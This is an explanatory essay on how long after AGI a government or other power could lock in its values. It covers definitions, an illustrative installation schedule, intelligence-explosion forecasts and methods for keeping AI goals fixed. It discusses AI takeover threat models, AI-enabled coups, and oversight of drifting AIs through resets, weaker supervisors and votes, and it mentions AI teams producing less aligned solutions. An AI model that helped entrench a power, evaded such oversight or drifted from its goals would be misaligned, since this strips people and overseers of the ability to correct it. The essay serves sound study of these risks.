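# How soon after AGI values and institutions could be locked in

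## What would have to be installed, and how the time is counted

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do any job a person can do. Some philosophers and AI researchers think it could let whichever government, company, alliance or other party controls it keep its values or laws in force for as long as civilisation lasts. They call this lock-in. Many rulers have wanted it. The pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every Egyptian god but Aten, and he put up monuments and gave them names meaning that they would stand forever. After he died, the old religion gradually came back and people pulled many of the monuments down. Akhenaten had no way to make his successors share his values. Someone with AGI might have one, because software does not age, can be copied exactly, and could do the work of the soldiers and officials every ruler has depended on so far.

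The time needed to set up such a system is counted from the day AGI first exists, whenever that turns out to be. Building a police force or a court out of AGI would take time, and other people could use that time to object.

### What the words mean

The most careful account of the idea is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper defines AGI as AI good enough that someone could build a system to do every task at least as well, and at least as cheaply, as any particular human. This is a high standard, because a system that matched a surgeon but cost a hundred times the surgeon's wage would not qualify, and "every task", taken literally, includes plumbing as well as tax law.

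*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) sets a lower bar, counting as AGI a system that does at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. On that definition, any years spent getting from desk work to manual work count as time after AGI, while on the stricter definition they come before it. Two people can therefore disagree about "how long after AGI" only because they define AGI differently. Even the stricter definition only describes what one system can do, not how many copies the available chips can run or how many robots exist for them to operate.

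Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of humanity's long-run future becomes locked in at some moment if there was notable uncertainty before that moment about how it would turn out, and much less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes left that have more than a trivial probability. These probabilities are the ones an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like the human one, while still having to treat things like the weather as chance. Human extinction counts as a form of lock-in under this definition.

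They worry most about global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will ever adopt one from outside it. The lock-in need not be permanent; a few million years is enough if that period substantially affects how good the long-run future is.

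The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as the point when key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it depends on who can change what, which becomes unclear once there are AI systems designed to dislike certain changes. It is also unclear whether change is possible under a dictator who could free everyone tomorrow but never will. MacAskill makes much the same point in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he says that in some of the central cases the people in power could change society but won't.

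The probabilistic definition has no clear threshold, as MacAskill admits, since nobody has fixed how much uncertainty is "notable". It also treats a tyrant's rash decree the same way as the settled view of a society that has thought hard and remains open to argument. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of Formation Research, a group that works on lock-in risk, uses a simpler definition, in which some feature of the world, typically a bad one, stays stable for centuries, millennia or longer. The founder concedes that this is a bit vague. It is also less useful for dating lock-in, because nobody could confirm a case for centuries, whereas a shift in the odds happens at a particular time, even if the people living through it can't measure it.

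Finnveden and colleagues claim that lock-in would be technologically feasible, given AGI and enough investment. They say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They also don't claim that highly stable institutions would be feasible immediately after AGI, since developing AI with the right stabilizing characteristics could take more time. But they think AI well below human level in some areas might be enough, in which case part of the work could start before AGI. They regard their arguments about preserving information and surviving disruption as solid, but are less sure about AI keeping its goals.

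The claim that an institution could last for millions of years also assumes that a large majority of the economic and military powers have already agreed to set it up and have given it the means to defend itself. That condition is hard to meet, and meeting it would take up most of the time between AGI and lock-in.

### A constitution with an AGI to enforce it

A stabilizing mechanism is any arrangement of AI systems, institutions or equipment that keeps a set of values or rules in force against drift and opposition. MacAskill has an example concrete enough to work with. Suppose that after AGI a single power dominates the world militarily, and that it wants to fix some constitution, possibly a very complicated one, for good. It would do four things:

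1. Align an AGI to the constitution, so that the AGI understands the text and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give that AGI the means of enforcement. It might run the country outright. Or every military and police AI might obey the constitution, watch for attempts to build disloyal ones, and turn to the AGI when the text is unclear.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained neural network) in several places, so that no single fire or raid can destroy it.
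4. Reload the original from time to time and have it check that the AIs doing the daily enforcement, which go on learning, still hold to the constitution.

MacAskill compares the last step to a Supreme Court that could conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

Written down like that, it sounds like a software project. Storing the copies really is one, and an easy one. The rest needs a good deal more:

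- capable AI, able to interpret the constitution and do the jobs that enforcement involves
- goal-stable AI, which keeps pursuing its original goal as it learns and as conditions change
- information about opponents, such as who is organising and who is building weapons or a rival AI
- physical force to stop them
- computing and electricity to run all the copies
- authority to deploy the system, meaning someone who is entitled (or at any rate able) to order the army, the police and the ministries to use it

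Loyal people could at first provide much of what is on this list, except the two kinds of AI. Soldiers and police already provide force, informers and clerks provide information, engineers keep the data centres and power stations running, and officials turn a leader's wishes into orders. People can also do some of the AIs' work, but their loyalty wavers and they eventually die.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that even dictators rely on others today, because they need personnel to use military force and civil servants to run the government. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that these supporters can abandon or overthrow a leader who disappoints them, and that a loyal automated army and bureaucracy would end that dependence. A regime that begins with human police can begin sooner than one that waits for machines, but until machines replace those police, thousands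 of people have a chance to refuse, leak or change sides.

The first version might not have to be very complete. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant actor might start with just enough stability to last a few decades and improve on it during that time. They also suspect, more speculatively, that the actor would not need to watch everything, but would have to control access to serious military capabilities, stop anyone from escaping its reach by settling in space, and possibly stop some ideas from spreading. But they are describing an institution that already has a wide military lead over everyone else. An institution that is still gaining power has rivals with armies of their own, and it would presumably need to know much more about them.

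### Feasible, installed, irreversible

People tend to conflate three dates when they discuss lock-in. The first is when a mechanism becomes technically feasible, so that someone with enough money and determination could build it. The second is when it is installed, meaning it works and can hold off its opponents. The third is the point of no return, after which nobody can realistically undo it.

A long time could pass between lock-in becoming feasible and the necessary systems being installed. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, offers a guess about a similar delay in the ordinary economy, between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that this takes under three years and a 50% chance that it takes under ten. The delay covers releasing the AI, getting past regulation and training it for particular uses.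 These are one person's numbers, and they cover offices across a whole economy rather than one government's police force. A determined ruler would need far fewer people to agree. Still, it would be odd to assume that there would be no delay.

The point of no return can come before either of the other dates. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo made this argument about AI systems seizing power from humans. In one of his cases, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and there is no time to convince competitors of the danger before they build and release their own. The conquest might still take years, but it is already too late to prevent. In another case, AI is good at persuasion and not much else, and it has damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously.

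The same logic applies to human rulers. A regime's opponents could lose their influence over the courts, the press and the officer corps well before any AGI enforces anything. MacAskill also thinks the point of no return might come well before the lock-in mechanisms exist, if a group can use each period in power to secure a longer one.

Lock-in can also come after installation. A new system might withstand its opponents this year but lose to them in three years, for example because a foreign rival has built better AI by then.

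Lock-in may not happen on a single day. Kokotajlo grants that influence over the future might be lost gradually over several years, and Finnveden and colleagues describe cases in which values become highly stable with no clear moment when it happened. To date a gradual change, a forecaster has to pick a threshold, such as the day when the chance of a reversal falls below one in ten. Two forecasters who agree on every fact could give dates years apart if they pick different thresholds.

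### One country or the whole world

MacAskill does not think a global hegemon is necessary, though his example assumes one to make the idea vivid. A single country could install an AGI-enforced constitution within its own borders, and this could last indefinitely if the country later came to dominate the world or kept a stable share of world power. Two countries could also bind themselves by treaty and align all their military and police AIs to it. Each would have to be able to verify the other's systems, which MacAskill thinks future methods for reading neural networks could make possible, at least in principle.

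Domestic entrenchment and global lock-in take different amounts of time. A government that wants to entrench itself at home has to defeat its domestic opponents, who in many countries have no army. Existing police and cameras may be enough for much of this. But an outside power could still end that government's rule, and values are not locked in globally while other powerful states hold different ones. Global lock-in requires the defeat or consent of every powerful actor. Getting consent could be faster than conquest if verification worked, but one reluctant great power can delay the whole process.

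So "how long until lock-in?" has at least two answers, one for a single country and one for the whole world. National lock-in would presumably take much less time, and it can be a stage on the way to global lock-in.

### Adding up the time

Installation time runs from AGI until the lock-in mechanism works and can withstand its opponents. Estimating it is ordinary project planning. Components built in parallel take as long as the slowest one, while the times for steps that must wait for one another add up. The chain of dependent steps that takes the longest, called the critical path, sets the earliest possible finishing date.

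Response time is how long others need to notice the attempt, decide what to do, and stop it or match it. When both times are counted from the same moment, entrenchment succeeds only if installation time is shorter than response time. Even then it could fail, since the AI might not do what its makers intended.

Here is a schedule for a hypothetical government that gets AGI in month 0 and starts at once. The durations are made up to show the arithmetic.

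| Step | Has to wait for | Months needed | Ready in month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align and test the constitutional AGI | nothing | 12 | 12 |
| Pass a law giving it command of police and army | nothing | 6 | 6 |
| Link existing cameras and records | the law | 4 | 10 |
| Build data centres and their power supply | nothing | 18 | 18 |
| Build factories and a first batch of robots | nothing | 24 | 24 |
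| Connect everything and run trials | all of the above | 6 | 30 |

Installation would take 30 months in total. Adding up all the durations gives 70, which is far too long because most of the tasks overlap. Counting only the longest task gives 24, which is too short because the trials cannot start until the robots arrive. If opponents need 20 months to respond, they would finish ten months before the installation is complete.

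If the government aligns its AGI in six months instead of twelve, the total is still 30 months, because the robots are the slowest item. If alignment takes twelve months but loyal police replace the robots, the data centres become the slowest item and the total falls to 24 months, which is still too slow. If the government also takes over existing data centres, the longest chain is the AGI plus the trials, which takes 18 months, and the government wins by two months. Only in this last case would faster work on the AGI save any time.

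These shortcuts carry risks, however. The police can refuse to take part, and commandeering data centres is hard to miss. Opponents who would otherwise have needed 20 months to respond might need only 12 after seeing it. A shortcut can therefore reduce opponents' response time by more than it reduces installation time.

Starting both clocks in month 0 is also a simplification. A government could draft the law and pour the foundations years before AGI, and its opponents could prepare too. The durations would also change once AGI was helping with the work. It might greatly shorten the software steps, but it would not make the concrete set faster.

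## How fast AI could improve once it does AI research

The AI available in month 0 of that schedule might be far weaker than the AI available in month 12. AGI could do AI research, so a company with AGI could run a great many copies of it to do that work. These copies might build a better AI, which would do even better research. Anyone trying to set up or prevent a lock-in would then have much stronger AI for the later steps than for the early ones.

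Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes three ways AI could speed up its own progress: improving software, designing better chips, and building more chips with the help of robots. "Software" here covers training methods, data and anything else that gets more out of a given chip. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that better software can be used almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Most of any acceleration in the first year or two after AGI would therefore have to come from software. Researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for AI progress that keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips because AI is improving the software.

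Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers, the chips one such company already has could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers, assuming running costs are similar to today's.

### Doublings and diminishing returns

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because researchers find the easy improvements first. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) weigh the added research effort against the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The result depends on r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. A doubling of software means an improvement equivalent to being able to run twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

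If r is 2, one doubling of cumulative effort produces two doublings of software, so each doubling of software requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.41. For any r, the factor is 2^(1/r). Because the total grows by this factor every time, the new work needed for each doubling does too. But each doubling of software also effectively doubles the AI workforce, which then does the work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

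Here is what that means if the first doubling takes three months:

| r | Each doubling takes | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 3, 2.1, 1.5, 1.1 | 10 months |
| 1 | as long as the last | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 30 months |
| 0.5 | twice as long as the last | 3, 6, 12, 24 | 256 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. When r is 2, an endless series of doublings would take only about 10 months in total, so the formula implies infinitely good software within a year. In practice some limit would stop the improvement first, but we can't work out from the formula where that limit is.

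Three months is a plausible starting point for the time it takes to halve the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that this halving time was about eight months for language models between 2012 and 2023, and they think it is closer to six once they include improvements made after the main training run. The figure was 16 months for image recognition and 25 days for the video game Dota. More efficient training can also produce a smarter model, which is more useful than extra copies, so some forecasters shorten the six months to three.

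The table assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, which is optimistic because researchers duplicate one another's work and compete for the same chips. To allow for this, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden multiply the exponent by a number p in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their median for p is 0.3, which means doubling the workforce makes research only about 23% faster. With r still at 2 and a first doubling of three months, the series takes about 30 months instead of 10. So r determines whether progress speeds up at all, but different values of p can change how long the series takes by years.

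### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

Davidson and Houlden start from the day a company fully automates its AI research. They imagine it replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. It gets no more chips after that, and it never stops to check whether its new systems are safe or legal. The forecast depends mainly on three parameters:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
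|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room left before software hits its limits, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

To estimate the immediate speed-up, Davidson and Houlden used a survey of five AI researchers on how much faster AI progress would go with this much extra labour. The answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, which works out at about 10 times for software alone. The researchers' separate answers about each source of speed-up implied 28 times, and a simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, below all three estimates, partly because weaker AI would probably have made the easiest improvements already.

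Davidson and Houlden based their value for r on an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch found that in computer vision, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden doubled this to 2.8, because efficient training also makes AI more capable, and raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after training. Then they cut it to 3 because researchers would no longer get more chips for experiments, to 1.7 because some past discoveries only worked on ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will probably get worse with time. Each adjustment is reasonable enough, but most are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, the value below which the forecast changes from accelerating progress to slowing progress.

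The estimates of the limits are even less certain. A person uses something like 10^24 calculations to learn over a lifetime. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 calculations to train, so matching a human learner would be a 10,000-fold improvement. They then estimate how much more efficiently than a human an AI could learn, given better teaching material, more study time and a brain whose size isn't limited by a skull. Altogether, they estimate room for an improvement of between 6 and 16 powers of ten. The largest gain they could find in Epoch's records was a hundredfold, over three years.

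They ran simulations with values drawn at random from these ranges. In about 60% of them, AI made at least three years of progress at the recent pace within one year, counting improvements from both chips and software. In about 40%, that much progress happened within four months. At least ten years of progress happened within one year in about 20% of simulations, and within four months in about 10%. For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, to ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden don't expect thirty years of progress in one year unless someone finds a radically new approach to AI.

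Davidson and Houlden describe their inputs as heavily influenced by guesswork and warn of "garbage in, garbage out". In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) calculate that properly accounting for the computing power research uses cuts the returns to research, r, by about two thirds, to below 1. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter for the same reason. With the larger cut and their other adjustments unchanged, their median estimate of r would have been roughly 0.5 rather than 1.2, and progress would slow down after the initial jump. Ho and Whitfill want AI companies to settle the question with experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each team achieves.

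Chan and colleagues use other estimates by the same two researchers, which put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three branches of AI. They say AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress. This isn't a fully independent check on Davidson's work, since he and Eth are among the paper's 22 authors.

In the first year after AGI, the initial jump in the pace of progress may matter more than whether r is above 1, which is the focus of much of this argument. At Davidson and Houlden's medians, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before, so nearly all the early speed comes from the immediate eightfold jump. If r were 0.8, there would be no explosion, and progress would slow from the first day. But with the same jump and p at 0.3, the first twenty doublings of software would still take about 13 months, compared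 with five years at the recent pace. A low r rules out the most extreme scenarios, but entrenching a government doesn't require unlimited intelligence.

### Whether computing power would hold research back

The immediate jump is also uncertain. AI researchers usually have to run experiments on chips to find out whether an idea works. If a million new researchers had to share the existing chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments. Ideas also get harder to find, so each new one may take more experiments than the last.

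Davidson sets out a more exact version of this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It borrows a formula that economists use for factories:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power, L is research labour (human or AI), and α is the weight given to computing power, which he sets at one half. ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and computing power stays at today's level, progress cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's pace, however much labour is added.

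Epoch cited an estimate from American manufacturing of about −0.4 for ρ. At that value, AI progress could reach at most about 6 times today's pace, even with an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers. According to Davidson, economists' estimates for other settings range from −1.2 to −0.15, so the maximum could be anywhere from about 2 to about 100 times today's pace.

Davidson doubts that the factory estimates of ρ apply to AI research. Economists measured ρ where the ratio of workers to machines varied by a factor of about two, whereas automating AI research could change it by many powers of ten. The workers in those studies also didn't get smarter or think faster. In long-run studies, ρ tends to be closer to zero because firms find better uses for extra workers when they have time to reorganise, and fast-thinking AIs might reorganise in weeks. He adds that better algorithms reduce the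 computation each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips.

A sceptic can reply that small experiments don't count, because what works in a small model often fails in a large one. Davidson answers that algorithms have kept improving over the past ten years, even though training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips and the world therefore has enough chips for fewer near-full-size experiments. This is a good answer, but the largest training runs also kept growing during those years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. It considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if it is used in a big enough training run. Automated researchers could then discover much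 better methods but not benefit from them until someone built more data centres.

Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. If so, a shortage of chips would hardly matter early on but would matter a lot once research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. He measures AI progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

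Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data from AI companies instead of factories. They checked whether OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used more computing power per employee between 2014 and 2024 when salaries rose relative to the price of computing, which would suggest that computing power and people can replace each other. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, and any value above 1 means that a fixed supply of computing power would not limit how fast research could go. When they counted near-full-size experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Both estimates are weak evidence,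 because they rest on 27 data points and on the assumption that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

Training time could also slow progress. A leading model can take three months or more to train, so a company whose software doubled in efficiency every two weeks would develop new methods faster than it could train models with them. Davidson and Houlden tested this by assuming that companies use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs, and their results hardly changed. Chan and colleagues note that companies could also keep improving a model after its main training run, but say it is unclear how much a model can improve this way.

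### What the 2026 evidence shows

AI already does a lot of AI research. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's research and development AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution. The index also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did a quarter of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would take only a quarter less time. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

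Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether the feedback loop could already keep accelerating on its own. They multiply three numbers together, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

- the return to research, which they put at 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both been roughly tripling every year
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
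- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve, which they put at 6.5

They have "almost no evidence" for the second number, so they work out how large it would have to be, and get 0.15. That means each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests, would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic have said that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which is too low for the loop. At 15% per point, Claude would have made them more than nine times as productive.

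The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. The 15% threshold may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues base it on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. If that estimate is right and nothing else changes, the threshold drops to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The finding that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is therefore a reasonable best guess, but changing one disputed input could reverse it. Cunningham and colleagues also think each point is worth more now than it used to be.

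Progress might accelerate more in some abilities than in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer straight away, so it could become superb at making training code run faster while staying mediocre at judging, say, which colonels are likely to disobey an order. Some gains also run out quickly. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

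The newest estimate is in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI policy research group. Tadepalli objects to models in which enough mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one. For example, he says no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets from each chip on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI can't do limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. An intelligence explosion requires returns above 1 on both.

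Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45, based largely on how quickly AI has moved on to longer tasks, and the return on efficiency at 1.07. The plausible range for efficiency is 0.45 to 2.52, so the true value could easily be above or below 1. A software intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, so even after a year of much better data, the chance of one still looks roughly even. It never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs 85% of the time in the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, and including it would presumably lower the 49%.

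### A century in a decade

Developing a new weapon or sensor takes more than clever AI, so a forecast for AI research doesn't automatically apply to technology in general. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse make the broader claim that advanced AI will probably bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. The Manhattan Project would begin in October 1926, the bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours.

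Their argument rests on growth rates. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power used in training runs grows about 4.5 times a year, algorithms need about a third as much computing power as the year before to get the same result, and techniques applied after training add perhaps another threefold gain. They estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's. This makes little difference while AI contributes little to research. Once AI does about as much research as people do, the total starts to grow at roughly AI's rate, and technology might advance ten times as fast as before even with steep diminishing returns.

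But cognitive labour is only part of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the biggest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where reasoning and simulation can achieve a lot. They expect smaller gains in particle physics and drug development, where researchers have to build accelerators or wait to see whether patients recover. Chan and colleagues go further and allow that even AI better than people at everything might not speed up technology very much, because it takes time to run experiments, set up supply chains for unusual materials and comply with regulations. That seems too pessimistic for technology as a whole, since better planning would surely prevent many failed experiments. But it could easily be true of any one invention, such as a new battery, where having ten times as many ideas doesn't help much if each design needs a year of testing.

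"A century in a decade" is therefore an average over fields that would progress at very different speeds. A government trying to entrench itself could have better software for analysing intercepted messages within weeks, but a new kind of robot would still need prototypes, field trials and a factory.

### Months or years

The schedule depends on how long it takes to get from AGI to much stronger AI, here meaning three years of progress at the recent pace. Davidson and Houlden's simulations give about a 40% chance of getting there within four months of automating AI research, and about a 40% chance of needing more than a year. If automated researchers didn't speed up progress and companies kept adding chips at the recent rate, it would take three years. A slowdown in the supply of chips could make it longer. The evidence from 2026 gives little reason to narrow the range of a few months to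 about three years.

Some of that time might pass before AGI exists. On the strict definition, AGI has to be able to do both manual work and research. Chan and colleagues think AI may well automate AI research before most other jobs, because nearly all of it happens on computers and AI companies know the work so well. In that case, by the time AI could do manual work such as plumbing, it might already be far better than any human scientist. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's lower standard, which leaves out physical work, more of the improvement would come after month 0.

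Stronger AI would shorten the steps that are mostly thinking, such as writing the software that links cameras to police records, designing a data centre or working out which officials might object. It would do less to shorten steps that depend on deliveries or votes. Opponents with access to it could also respond faster, which could offset part of the time saved on installation.

One step, testing the AI, might even take longer. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to understand a new system before using it to build the next. A ruler who wants an AI to enforce a constitution for a thousand years would have good reason to pause. If testing takes twelve months and AI makes several years' worth of progress in that time, the AGI will be obsolete by the time it passes. The ruler would then have to either rely on an enforcer that a rival's newer AI might outwit or start the tests again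 with a stronger one.

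## Building AI systems whose goals stay fixed

A ruler who wants an AGI to enforce a constitution has three problems. The first is preserving the AGI's software without errors for a very long time, which engineers learned to do decades ago. The second is getting the AGI to adopt the constitution as its goal, which nobody can yet do reliably. The third is making sure the AGI keeps that goal as it continues to learn. There is hardly any experience with this, because no general-purpose AI has spent years learning on the job.

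### Storing a goal

Computer memory occasionally fails, turning a stored 1 into a 0. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of going wrong in a given year. With three copies, the chance that two or more go wrong is about 1 in 3,400, and with five, the chance that three or more do is about 1 in 100,000. If a program checks every year and fixes any copy that disagrees with the rest, the errors can't build up.

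Finnveden and colleagues note in *AGI and Lock-in* that more efficient error-correcting codes can make errors arbitrarily rare while multiplying the storage needed by only a small factor. Copying also protects calculations, with several machines doing each step and the most common answer going into the next one.

All of this assumes the errors are independent. A fire would destroy every copy in a data centre at once, which is why MacAskill's plan keeps copies in several places. Fires are also easy to notice, so the owner can replace the lost copies long before anything destroys the rest. Storing copies this way would take days or weeks to set up, because it mostly means copying files to existing data centres.

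Storing the text of the constitution wouldn't be enough to settle questions its founders didn't foresee. The Bible's writers, for example, left too little information about their views for us to know what they would think of gene editing. An AGI could spend months discussing difficult cases with the founders, and the ruler could then store the AGI for later generations to consult.

However, error correction only guarantees that the computer runs the AGI's software correctly. It does not stop the AGI from changing its mind after reading a persuasive argument, because the computer has made no error in that case.

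### Giving the AI the intended goal

Researchers call the second problem alignment. Finnveden and colleagues count an AI as aligned if it is good at achieving the intended goal and all its failures are accidents. An aligned AI might arrest the wrong person by mistake, but it would never look for ways to bring down the government it works for. Alignment is hard because developers can't write a goal directly into a neural network. They reward good behaviour in training, and several different goals could lead to that behaviour.

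Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in would require only a fairly easy version of alignment. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to align a superintelligence. The AI could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban any better AI that might compete with it. Its values wouldn't have to match its makers' exactly. For example, an AI that enforces a weapons ban could get some borderline cases wrong as long as it stops every serious violation. They think this version is probably solvable "given enough time and investment", but they don't estimate how much time.

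The first two concessions only help a ruler who already dominates the world. A ruler with rivals can't ban the rivals' AI, which might soon be far better than human-level. So rulers with rivals, who would be in the greatest hurry, would have to solve the harder version of the problem.

### Keeping the goal while the AI learns

People's values seem to be mixed up with their habits, intuitions and beliefs, so learning something new can change what they want. Finnveden and colleagues think the same could be true of AGI. If an AGI instead kept its goal in one file and its knowledge in another, protecting the first file would solve most of the third problem. An AGI's concepts might also change. Suppose the constitution protects "citizens", and a century later people start making digital copies of their minds. The AGI would have to decide whether the copies are citizens, and it could decide wrongly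 while still trying to follow the constitution.

There is a little experimental evidence on how firmly training fixes an AI's behaviour. In *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis*, Amaral and Aschheim (2025) trained four small language models to act like a cautious scientist and measured how consistently each refused requests when users tried to steer it. One model's consistency score rose from about 47% to 64% within 20 training steps, but by step 75 it had drifted back towards its starting level. Another's rose from about 17% to over 80%, partly because the model began adding more disclaimers. So training can change behaviour very quickly, but the change may be shallow or temporary. These models are too small for the results to mean much for AGI.

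Finnveden and colleagues describe several ways an institution could limit drift even if its individual AIs sometimes changed their goals.

An institution could keep its AI systems' goals fixed by resetting them regularly. Testers would try out an AI in the situations its job is likely to involve and save that version. The AI would then work for a day, say, before the institution erased what it had learned and started again from the saved version. Shorter sessions leave less time for its goals to drift and give testers fewer possible inputs to check. Resetting is easy to do now and would suit an AI that processes passports, but an AI that has been investigating a conspiracy for two years has to remember what it found. It could keep notes between sessions, though anything in the notes that had changed its goals might do so again.

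For long jobs, the institution could use copies that have seen less of the material as supervisors. If an AI spends months designing a weapon, for example, copies that have spent only a few hours on the subject would have to approve each new idea. They couldn't tell whether every choice was the best one, but they might be able to stop a disastrous one, and they wouldn't have read whatever had changed the designer's goals. This works best when the supervisors are about as capable as the AI they supervise, because a much more capable AI could get a harmful design approved without their noticing the harm. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each new AI only slightly stronger than the old ones and having several old ones check every decision it makes, but they describe this as a hope. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that researchers in "scalable oversight", the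 study of how to supervise AI smarter than its supervisors, are still working on the problem.

Majority votes can protect against random drift. Suppose nine copies of an AI with slightly different experiences judge the same case, and each has a 5% chance of having drifted. If they drift independently, the chance that five or more have drifted is about 1 in 30,000. But if a single argument can corrupt all nine, the vote gives no protection. This is a serious worry because copies of the same AI have the same weaknesses. Groups may also have problems of their own. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

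The institution could also bring back the original AGI as a judge, which MacAskill compares to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. A freshly loaded copy can't have drifted, but it knows nothing about events since its creation, and whoever briefs it could influence its verdict. Finnveden and colleagues suggest loading many copies, giving them the facts in different orders, and letting them discuss what later copies should be told. If the verdict depended on the order, or if a copy that knew less was confident that a better-informed one had broken a basic rule, the institution would have reason to suspect drift.

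If the copies still couldn't agree, the institution could choose a safe but imperfect option and keep its AIs away from the troublesome argument in future. A very cautious institution could even stop all progress in philosophy or technology so that no new questions came up. Only an institution without serious rivals could do this, since a country that stopped improving its technology would soon be unable to defend itself.

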